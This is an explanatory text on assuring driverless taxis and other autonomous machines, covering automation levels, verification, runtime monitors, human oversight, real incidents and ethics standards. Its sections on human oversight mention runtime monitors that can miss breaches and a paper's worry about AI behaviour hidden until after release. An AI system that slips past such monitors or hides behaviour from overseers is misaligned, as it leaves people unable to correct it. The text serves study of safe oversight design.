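# Designing and assuring fully autonomous machines: open design, verification and ethics

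## What a fully autonomous machine is and what it means to trust one

A fully autonomous machine chooses and carries out its actions, within limits set by its makers, with no person supervising it in real time. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes research on others, including drones that inspect underground mines, robots that photograph radioactive areas of nuclear plants, and underwater vehicles that follow cables and pipes. Such machines can go to places that are too dangerous for people, but they have to handle problems without help. For example, a drone that loses its signal in a mine, where satellite positioning does not reach, must retrace its path and land by itself.

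Assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a machine will behave acceptably. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many problems of assurance also arise with conventional machines. These problems matter more when there is little or no human oversight, which is a person's ability to notice what a machine is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it.

### Automatic, supervised and fully autonomous

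Some machines that act without a person are merely automatic. Emergency braking in an ordinary car makes one fixed response to one trigger, and then the driver continues driving. A supervised machine does more, for longer, while a person watches it or stands ready to take over. A fully autonomous machine operates with nobody watching it or standing ready to take over.

SAE J3016, the scale engineers use for road vehicles, draws these lines in detail. It is named after the engineering association behind it, and ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the same technical content. The levels depend on who or what does three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, and handling the fallback, when something breaks or conditions change too much for the car to go on as before. The scale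 does not count choosing the destination as part of driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
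| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A Level 3 car falls short of full autonomy because it still depends on someone ready to step in. It might do all the driving in a motorway traffic jam while the person at the wheel looks elsewhere. But if it comes to a crash scene it cannot handle, it alerts that person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do.

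At Level 4 the car must perform the fallback itself and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car with a serious fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and call for help, or it might just stop in its lane. Both can satisfy the definition, though stopping in the lane is much more dangerous on a fast road at night.

The limits in the last column are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, weather, speeds and other conditions the makers designed the machine for. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature designed for one neighbourhood in good weather. Level 4 therefore describes a car within a specific ODD, where nobody needs to stand by. Nobody has promised that the car can handle conditions outside its ODD, such as finding its lane in snow or merging at motorway speed.

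Even within one city, there can be a sharp limit on where a car drives fully autonomously. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, announced in *From the road* (2026) on 4 August that anyone in Dallas could hail a fully autonomous ride. It had not yet begun fully autonomous testing on the city's freeways, and it was still testing at the airport terminals.

A level also describes the roles that designers intended, not how well anyone performs them. Under the standard, a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. Similarly, a Level 4 label doesn't indicate how safely the car drives. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, note that the standard treats the levels as names for different kinds of system, but people still read them as a ranking. They also describe a simpler scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, with three modes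 called assisted, automated and autonomous. The ISO and SAE standard lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, but taxi companies and robotics researchers use it constantly.

### A driverless taxi service in one city

By late 2026 driverless taxis were a routine service in parts of the United States and China. Waymo's service reached 14 American cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

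Waymo went through the usual stages quickly in San Diego. In July it was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars there (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). In September it began admitting riders who had signed up in advance, and on 14 October it announced in its *From the road* (2026) post that the service was open to everyone.

The business reporter 刘 (2026), in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*, puts the worldwide fleet of the Chinese company Pony.ai at 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and that of its Chinese rival WeRide at more than 2,300 a month later. Neither count separates the cars that run without staff on board from the rest. In Europe, Pony.ai began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb in September, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). Autonomous machines are also used in space exploration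 and nuclear decommissioning. However, the mine, nuclear and underwater machines that Farrell and colleagues describe are research cases, and people still supervise some of them or direct their missions.

A hypothetical service on the Dallas pattern runs a few hundred electric cars in one mid-sized city, carrying passengers with no staff aboard. The ODD covers streets in the centre and inner suburbs with limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain. It excludes motorways, the airport, snow and flooded roads. Staff in an office provide remote assistance, which means they give a car advice or permission but do not drive it. If a lorry blocks the lane, an assistant may confirm that the taxi can cross the centre line to pass it, but the taxi decides when to go and does the steering. Remote assistance is not supervision, because nobody in the office watches each car continuously.

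A taxi is passing a parked van at 40 km/h, and a child may be standing behind the van. We will use this example to introduce most of the terms.

A hazard is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is the taxi's speed combined with a hidden patch of road closer than its stopping distance. Suppose the taxi takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 7.5 metres from 25 km/h. If the child steps out ten metres ahead, the faster taxi hits the child at roughly 30 km/h, while the slower one stops in time.

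So the designers require the taxi to pass a parked van at no more than 25 km/h. If the child steps out five metres ahead, the taxi still hits the child, at about 20 km/h. The chance of such a collision is part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place.

Verification means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Engineers might simulate the taxi passing thousands of vans and look for any case where it exceeds 25 km/h. Validation means checking that the requirements are right for the real use. For example, 25 km/h may well be too fast outside a primary school when classes end. Engineers often combine the two terms as "V&V". *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines the pair as a way to gain confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements. That definition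 takes the requirements as given, but a taxi can pass every verification test even if a requirement is wrong.

The software that recognises vans and children is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data, here labelled street images, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the machine against a rule while it operates. In the taxi, it compares the speed with the 25 km/h limit and brakes if the main software drives faster. A monitor can miss a breach if its inputs are wrong, which would happen if it relied on the same learned component to find the vans and that component missed one.

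An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. For the parked van, the safety case would use the stopping-distance calculation, the simulation results, the error rates of the learned component and the reasons for choosing 25 km/h to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In-service monitoring means collecting, analysing and reporting data on what the machine does after launch. The company would log every hard stop beside a parked vehicle and look for a pattern.

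An argument of this kind holds only for the surroundings and assumptions behind it. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) make this point about assurance in general in *Assured Autonomy*. Operators often change those surroundings. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). New streets may have steeper hills, trams, or more vans at the kerb, and someone has to check whether the old argument still covers them.

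### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people have towards a machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine and of those who make and run it. People may trust a dangerous taxi, or refuse a safe one because of a single frightening video. Kim and colleagues cite a survey, from before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car. Anyone who acts on that belief in a Level 2 car stops watching the road when they still need to watch it. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than for as much trust as possible.

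The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, a publicly funded group of research projects, breaks trustworthiness into these components:

- explainability, accountability and understandability to different users, so that a rider, an engineer and a crash investigator can each get an account they can use;
- robustness in changing and uncertain surroundings;
- assurance of design and operation through verification and validation;
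- confidence in the machine's ability to adapt its functions where it needs to;
- security against attacks on the machine, its users and its surroundings;
- governance and regulation of design and operation;
- attention to ethics and human values in deployment and use.

Chance and colleagues arrive at a similar list from a survey of the literature, with eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability". The last is how easily outsiders can verify, read and explain a system well enough to regulate it. They also cite Devitt, who treats reliability and accuracy as the two basic requirements from which everything else follows. The taxi example seems to count against this view, because a service could be reliable and accurate and still consistently refuse to pick anyone up in the poorer half of its area.

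Some of the qualities on the longer list are hard to measure. Chance and colleagues want each quality assessed objectively against a standard, but they concede that the standards for fairness, cooperation and adaptability still need work. An engineer can already measure a stopping distance, but assessing whether waiting times are fair across districts requires somebody to decide first what fair means. It is not obvious that the taxi company should make that decision.

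### What makes a design process open

In an open design process, people outside the company can see, question and influence the requirements, the evidence and the record of failures. For example, parents at the school can read the 25 km/h rule, the test results behind it and the log of hard stops since launch. They can ask why the figure is not 15, and the company has a process for changing it in response to a good objection. A company that only publishes its figures lets outsiders see them, but an open process must also let outsiders question and influence them.

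Open source is different from an open process. The company could keep its code private and still run an open process, or it could publish all of its code and still give the parents no way to change the speed.

Topcu and colleagues recommend that people take part in specifying, assessing and governing autonomous systems, and that assurance arguments be updated to reflect changes in a way all stakeholders can follow. Chance and colleagues lean towards expert steering groups that would define and rank the qualities where standards are immature. An expert group is quicker to convene but less likely to include the cyclist whom the taxi overtakes, who never agreed to take part. Both works draw on workshops or earlier literature, so their case for openness rests on reasoning, not on a trial comparing open and closed design.

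Farrell and colleagues describe one example, DAISY, a prototype that supports triage in emergency departments. Its developers worked with clinicians and patients, and the system applies rules that clinicians specified and can examine. DAISY only advises, and a clinician makes the final judgement. The approach also suits written rules far better than learned components, which contain no list of rules to read. Companies will want to protect trade secrets, so how much of the evidence outsiders see will probably be negotiated.

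### What goes when the operator goes

Conventional safety processes rest on the assumption that engineers can state a system's requirements completely and precisely before it enters service. Chance and colleagues trace this assumption to the usual sequence of requirements, design, implementation, testing and deployment. No list of requirements for driving on public roads has ever been complete, but the method arguably worked anyway because a person at the controls dealt with whatever the list had missed.

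The ISO and SAE taxonomy gives several examples of human drivers making up for failures in the vehicle. In one, a tyre bursts while a Level 3 system is driving, and the person feels the car lurch and takes over without waiting for a warning. In another, a camera fails, the steering assistance switches itself off, and the driver steers instead. Human drivers also interpret vague rules. The UK Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. People learn from experience what this means on a wet road in front of a lorry, but an engineer has to turn it into distances and speeds that a program can use.

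Without a driver, the designers must supply each of these abilities in advance. The taxi needs a sensor to detect a burst tyre, a backup for a failed camera and a numerical definition of "cutting in". It also needs a way to respond to a police officer directing it down a closed street, and the company needs staff who will answer when the police call. For situations that nobody foresaw, the designers can provide only a general response, which is to slow down, stop and ask for remote assistance. In the nuclear inspection project that Farrell and colleagues describe, the proposed design adds a safety system physically separate from the one controlling the robot, so that a single fault is less likely to disable both.

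Operators cause accidents too. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a machine and its operator, in which control passes between them at specific points, can introduce its own failures. The ISO and SAE text even allows designers of Level 4 cars to prevent a user from taking over, to reduce crash risk. Removing the operator eliminates one source of accidents but also the last defence against others, and which matters more depends on the machine and where it works.

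## Deciding whether the machine may act without a human supervisor

Before a company removes the safety drivers from its self-driving taxis, it needs to know what they do. A safety driver notices when something is wrong, judges what to do, intervenes in time, and bears responsibility for the result. A machine may take over some of these tasks well and others badly.

### What replaces the safety driver

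A safety driver can notice a smell of burning or a thump under the floor, but a driverless taxi's sensors, self-diagnosis and runtime monitors detect only the conditions that engineers designed them to detect. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A driver who had felt the impact would very probably have got out to look.

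Remote staff do not fill this gap. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo states that a car contacts a remote agent when its software encounters something ambiguous. An error that the software fails to detect therefore produces no request.

The driving software takes over most of the judgment. A Waymo agent may suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject it, for example if a cyclist is about to ride into that path. Waymo also says the car resolves most of its requests for help before an agent answers.

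The car's own fallback replaces most human intervention. If a Waymo car loses its link to the office, it looks for a safe place to pull over. Waymo's staff cannot steer the car, but they have a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a stuck car themselves as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

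Responsibility moves to the people who design, run and approve the service, since it cannot pass to the machine. Critics worry about a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice to the manufacturer. The Assembly committee points out that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and might eventually lose their licence.

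### Four forms of human oversight

| Arrangement | In the taxi | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The taxi waits for a "yes" before every overtaking manoeuvre | Too slow for traffic, and approval becomes a habit |
| A person watches and can intervene | A safety driver sits at the wheel | Attention lapses, and there is little time to react |
| Remote assistance | Staff answer when the taxi asks | Needs a request, a working link and a free member of staff |
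| No human | The taxi resolves the problem or stops | Nobody corrects an error while it is happening |

A driverless taxi at 40 km/h travels 33 metres in the three seconds a person might take to approve a manoeuvre, so the approval comes too late. Human approval suits slow, infrequent actions, such as a robot cutting a pipe in a nuclear plant. A taxi service can still use it for a few decisions where the car can wait, such as crossing the centre line to pass a broken-down lorry.

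Ordinary drivers increasingly supervise automated driving systems. EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on approving Tesla's supervised driving system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). A test company can at least train its safety drivers and limit their shifts, but a carmaker has much less control over how its customers supervise.

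California's 2026 regulations distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere does some or all of the driving in real time. Delay matters much more for remote driving. Waymo puts its median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for assistance. All seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the judgement is still human.

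### When supervision is only nominal

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper largely about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why watching a machine is hard. Designers automate what they can and leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the automated process, in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch such a process effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators' skills also fade without use, so they are likely to be out of practice when they have to step in, and the situation is likely to be unusual.

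In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them (28%) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders to keep watching did keep their eyes on the road. The drivers who crashed had noticed the obstacle but did not think they needed to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

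Even a driver who reacts needs time to take over. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people holding a phone or tablet. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 30 metres in 2.7 seconds, so a supervisor could not take over in time to help a child who steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead.

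Classification, prediction, emergency braking and human supervision all failed when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

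The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to relax when automation works. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one some months before the crash. The car nominally had a supervisor throughout, but its design required the driver to notice hazards without an alert. An alert when the car detected the hazard would have given the driver about twice as long as drivers need on average to take control.

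Safety drivers are still useful against some hazards. Even an inattentive driver has plenty of time to stop a taxi that is heading for a closed street at walking pace. A supervisor's value depends on how quickly each hazard develops, and a company can measure that instead of assuming it.

### Remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and mobile networks failed, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. A power cut can therefore make cars need human guidance more often while weakening the link they use to request it.

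Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a concentrated spike, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

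The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars had to be retrieved manually at least 63 times. The city also reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. The authority writes that over 1,500 taxis stalled, while the Assembly committee counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The committee's description is probably better, because one taxi can stop many times.

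An invented example shows why such a system fails suddenly. Suppose 300 taxis share five assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds. On a normal day each taxi asks for help once an hour, which keeps two or three assistants busy. In a power cut each taxi asks after every six minutes of driving and waits for the answer. The taxis would generate 3,000 requests an hour if they all kept moving, but five assistants can answer only 600. The system settles with about 60 taxis moving and 240 stopped in the road, each waiting about 24 minutes. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for more than 3,000 cars, and it will not disclose its planned ratio.

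Extra staff would not have solved everything. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free them in the right order. That is difficult when remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Anyone assessing a service would miss this weakness by testing only the car.

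Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the load on staff because the cars make more of the decisions, but the company then needs evidence that they decide well. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to the senator that it offers fewer taxis when its remote staff are overstretched. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

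A remote agent can answer promptly and still be wrong. In January 2026, one mistakenly told a stopped Waymo car in Austin that a school bus ahead had no active signals, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

### Meaningful human control

Sitting at the wheel doesn't guarantee control of a car, and perhaps people can control one without being in it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed this idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions for such control.

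The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects.

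The taxi partly meets the tracking condition. Its designers want to protect children the sensors cannot see, and the taxi slows down when a van blocks the view. If it still passes at 25 km/h outside a school at closing time, it follows their rule without serving the reason behind it. The power cut exposed a bigger failure. Everyone concerned had a reason to keep the streets clear for ambulances, but the cars that stopped to wait for confirmation did not respond to that reason.

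To check the tracing condition, the company can look for a person who could explain each hazard. One engineer might know the stopping distances, another how often the vision software misses a van, and an operations manager how many assistants are on shift. If nobody knows how the three combine, the condition fails. Topcu and colleagues add that engineers can trace a failure to its cause more easily if the system always does the same thing in the same state. That helps to explain a crash afterwards, but the condition still requires a person who understood the risk beforehand.

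The account is useful because it would rule out the arrangement in Tempe but could allow a well-run driverless service. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for responsiveness and no rule for whose reasons should prevail when a passenger is in a hurry and a cyclist wants more room.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks increase as people hand more control to a system. They write mainly about software agents built on language models. One of their reasons is that errors compound, because a wrong result at one step feeds into the next and people with less control have fewer chances to catch it. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

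They define full autonomy more narrowly than is usual in robotics, as the ability of a system to write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. A driverless taxi is one level lower on their scale, where people decide which functions exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. Their ban would therefore not apply to the taxi, but their claim that risk rises at each level would still count against it.

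In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue for a ban on systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. They worry about hidden behaviour that appears only after release, and they oppose setting an end date for the ban. The ban would not cover a taxi that adapts to roadworks but takes its destination from a passenger.

A good reply to both papers is that the people machines replace are dangerous too. Waymo reports in its letter that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its taxis had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, and it used ordinary drivers as the baseline, not the same taxis under supervision. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that giving up control always adds risk overall.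 Mitchell and colleagues themselves accept that hunger, mood and lack of sleep make people inconsistent in a way that machines are not. Their conclusions rest on a survey of products, literature and reported uses, sorted by the values at stake, rather than on measured rates of harm.

Bainbridge's work suggests that a semi-autonomous system is safer only if the person supervising it can do the job, and the test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle could not. There are also places where nobody can supervise. A drone in a mine must act alone once it is beyond radio range, and if it isn't allowed to, a person may have to go in instead.

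The critics have a stronger case about scale, because one rule can stop many driverless cars at once. A single confirmation rule stopped Waymo cars all over San Francisco in one evening, whereas a tired driver blocks one junction. An average crash rate does not capture this risk, so a company that removes its drivers has to assess it separately.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without a person are the hardest case. Adewumi and colleagues discuss Riesen (2022), who defends such weapons on moral grounds if they can reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen does not say whose laws these are or how anyone would validate the weapons' reliability. The laws are also hard to specify for a machine. A taxi's designers can turn "do not hit the child" into a stopping distance, but the laws of war also require an attacker to weigh expected harm to civilians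 against military advantage. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies, Cools and Maathuis (2024) report no practical method for automating that judgement.

Human supervision can also fail. Cools and Maathuis describe operators who accept even unjust decisions from a system, and others who constantly override it. An operator with a few seconds to approve each target may have formal control but too little time to judge the decision.

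Few international rules deal specifically with autonomous weapons, still. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution supporting further talks. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had until the treaty's 2026 review conference to formulate elements of a possible agreement. The group's mandate did not specify whether the agreement would be binding, and because the group works by consensus, a single state can block the result. A 2023 US Defense Department directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than human approval of every strike.

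### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The degree of oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action.

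The Act does not apply directly to driverless taxis, because vehicles fall under the EU's separate approval rules. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The Act does not apply to military systems at all.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates currently in force are in the latest consolidated text.

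### A procedure for the decision

The decision comes down to comparing the same machine with and without its supervisor. A company can do this in six steps.

1. **List the hazards and time them.** For each one, estimate the time between the first visible sign and the harm. Give the supervisor no credit where this is shorter than a realistic takeover time.

2. **Measure the supervisor.** Stage unannounced failures on a track or in a simulator, late in a shift as well as early. If supervisors notice half of them, judge 80% of those correctly and then act in time in half of the remainder, they catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

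3. **Compare the harm.** Let *h* be the number of harmful errors that the machine would make alone per million kilometres, and *p* the share that the supervisor catches. Let *a* be the harm that supervisors add through mistaken or clumsy takeovers, and *c* the harm from stranded cars that a person on board would have moved. If all harms are equally serious, the supervisor makes the service safer when *hp* + *c* is greater than *a*. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *a* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.02. With *h* at 2, the supervisor prevents 0.42 harms and adds 0.1, and should stay. With *h* at 0.3, the supervisor prevents 0.08 and adds 0.1, and the taxi is slightly safer without one. If *p* were really 0.3, the answer would flip again, so a company with such uncertain figures should keep the supervisor and collect more data. A service can also be too dangerous either way, and then it should not run at all.

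4. **Overload the replacements.** Rehearse a power cut, a network failure and a shortage of remote staff at the same time. Count how many cars block the road and for how long, and set a point at which the service shrinks automatically.

5. **Name the people.** For each serious hazard, find someone who understands how the whole arrangement handles it and has the authority to halt the service.

6. **Remove the supervisor in stages, and decide in advance what would bring one back.** Start with the streets and hours where the comparison is clearest. California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles, but a taxi with *h* at 2 would make only about 0.16 harmful errors over that distance, so a clean record proves little. The state can now also restrict part of a service without closing all of it, or require a person on board. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways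 after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, as Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported. A company should write down its own limits of this kind before launch, while it has less to lose by applying them.

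## Setting the standard of behaviour in an open process

A safety driver might wave a hesitant pedestrian across the road, or wait a little longer for someone with a walking frame. Once the drivers are gone, the company has to decide in advance how its taxis will treat other people, most of whom never chose to deal with the company. It needs to find out what those people want, settle their disagreements, and write down the required behaviour precisely enough to test.

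### From a value to a requirement

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes one way to do this. It gives the steps and leaves the choice of values to the people who follow them. It has much in common with participatory design, which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed in the 1970s so that workers could help design the computer systems they would have to use.

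The process begins with a description of how and where the machine will work and a list of everyone it affects. For the taxi, the list includes riders, remote assistants, cyclists, ambulance crews and pedestrians. "Pedestrians" is too broad a category, because a blind person waiting at a kerb and a teenager looking at a phone need different things from the taxi.

The team then finds out what these people value, such as safety, privacy or fairness. Following the standard, it looks at the system through several ethical theories. It considers the benefits and harms if the service became widespread, the service's effect on people's character and habits, and the duties the company would owe. When considering habits, the team might find that pedestrians will start stepping out in front of taxis that always stop.

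Concrete scenarios help people comment on a machine they have never encountered. Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024) records a British MP pointing out that blind people learn to keep to kerbs and corners. The minister, Anthony Browne, agreed that automated vehicles probably could not yet tell whether a pedestrian was blind. An engineer working only from traffic data might never have thought of this problem.

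The company then ranks its values, because they conflict. Slowing down for everyone near a kerb protects pedestrians, but it delays riders and may provoke the drivers behind. The company might, for example, rank fair treatment of pedestrians above journey time. It records the ranking and the reasons for it.

Finally, the team turns the ranked values into traceable requirements, so that anyone can follow a test result back to the value behind it. For the taxi, the chain might look like this:

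| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Fair treatment of pedestrians |
| Meaning for the taxi | A pedestrian's safety does not depend on height, skin colour, way of moving or ability to see the taxi |
| Ethical requirement | The taxi gives way to anyone waiting at a zebra crossing, without relying on that person to notice it |
| System requirement | Approaching at 40 km/h, the taxi detects the person at least 40 metres away in at least 99% of approaches, for each listed group separately |
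| Test | Repeated approaches to adults, children, wheelchair users and people with canes or guide dogs, by day and night, in dry weather and rain |

The 40 metres allows for gentle braking. With the same half-second reaction as in the parked-van example, a taxi braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian late, it can brake much harder and may still avoid a collision, but this frightens the pedestrian and uses up the safety margin.

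The words "for each listed group separately" matter most. Suppose the taxi detects 99.1% of other pedestrians in time but only 97% of wheelchair users, who make up one pedestrian in a hundred. Its overall rate is just under 99.1%, so it would pass a test based on the average, even though it misses wheelchair users more than three times as often as other pedestrians. If the rule only required equal rates, the company could satisfy it by detecting everyone equally badly.

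This requirement also avoids the difficulty that the minister conceded, because a taxi that treats every pedestrian as someone who may not have seen it does not need to work out who is blind.

The weakness of IEEE 7000 is that the company still controls how values are ranked. It could follow every step, put journey time first and produce traceable requirements that pedestrians would strongly object to. Whether the process is fair depends on who takes part and who can see the record.

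### Five pillars of ethical governance

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, looked at the organisation around the design team. They counted ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI published by December 2017, seven of them in that year alone, but found little evidence that anyone was putting such principles into practice. They proposed five pillars for a company that claims to govern itself ethically:

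1. Publish an ethical code of conduct, and give employees a way to raise concerns, in confidence if necessary.
2. Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation, instead of leaving the subject to one ethics manager.
3. Practise responsible innovation, which includes involving wider stakeholders, assessing the ethical risks of every new product and acting on the results.
4. Be transparent about the process, for example by publishing the ethics board's membership and terms of reference, along with case studies of risk assessments.
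5. Really value ethical governance, so that it is more than a smokescreen for other aims such as shareholder returns.

The fourth pillar concerns the transparency of the people who design a machine. Winfield and Jirotka distinguish this from transparency of the product, which lets people find out why the machine acted as it did. A taxi company could meet the fourth pillar by publishing how it ranked pedestrians' interests against riders', even if nobody could explain why a particular taxi swerved.

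Outsiders can check a published code or a list of board members fairly easily, but not sincerity, and the two researchers admit that it is hard to find evidence for the fifth pillar. A reasonable substitute is to look for a case where the process made the company give something up, for example by delaying a launch because of a risk assessment.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has been trying to set a national standard of behaviour for self-driving vehicles, largely in public. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers will use the statement when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and when they review the vehicles'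 performance each year.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation document on the draft, reports that the Law Commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland suggested three possible standards in their joint review: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions left the choice to ministers.

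The previous government chose the competent and careful driver as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this choice and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, but raising it would have added to the worries of others, who doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one or that it would reduce collisions.

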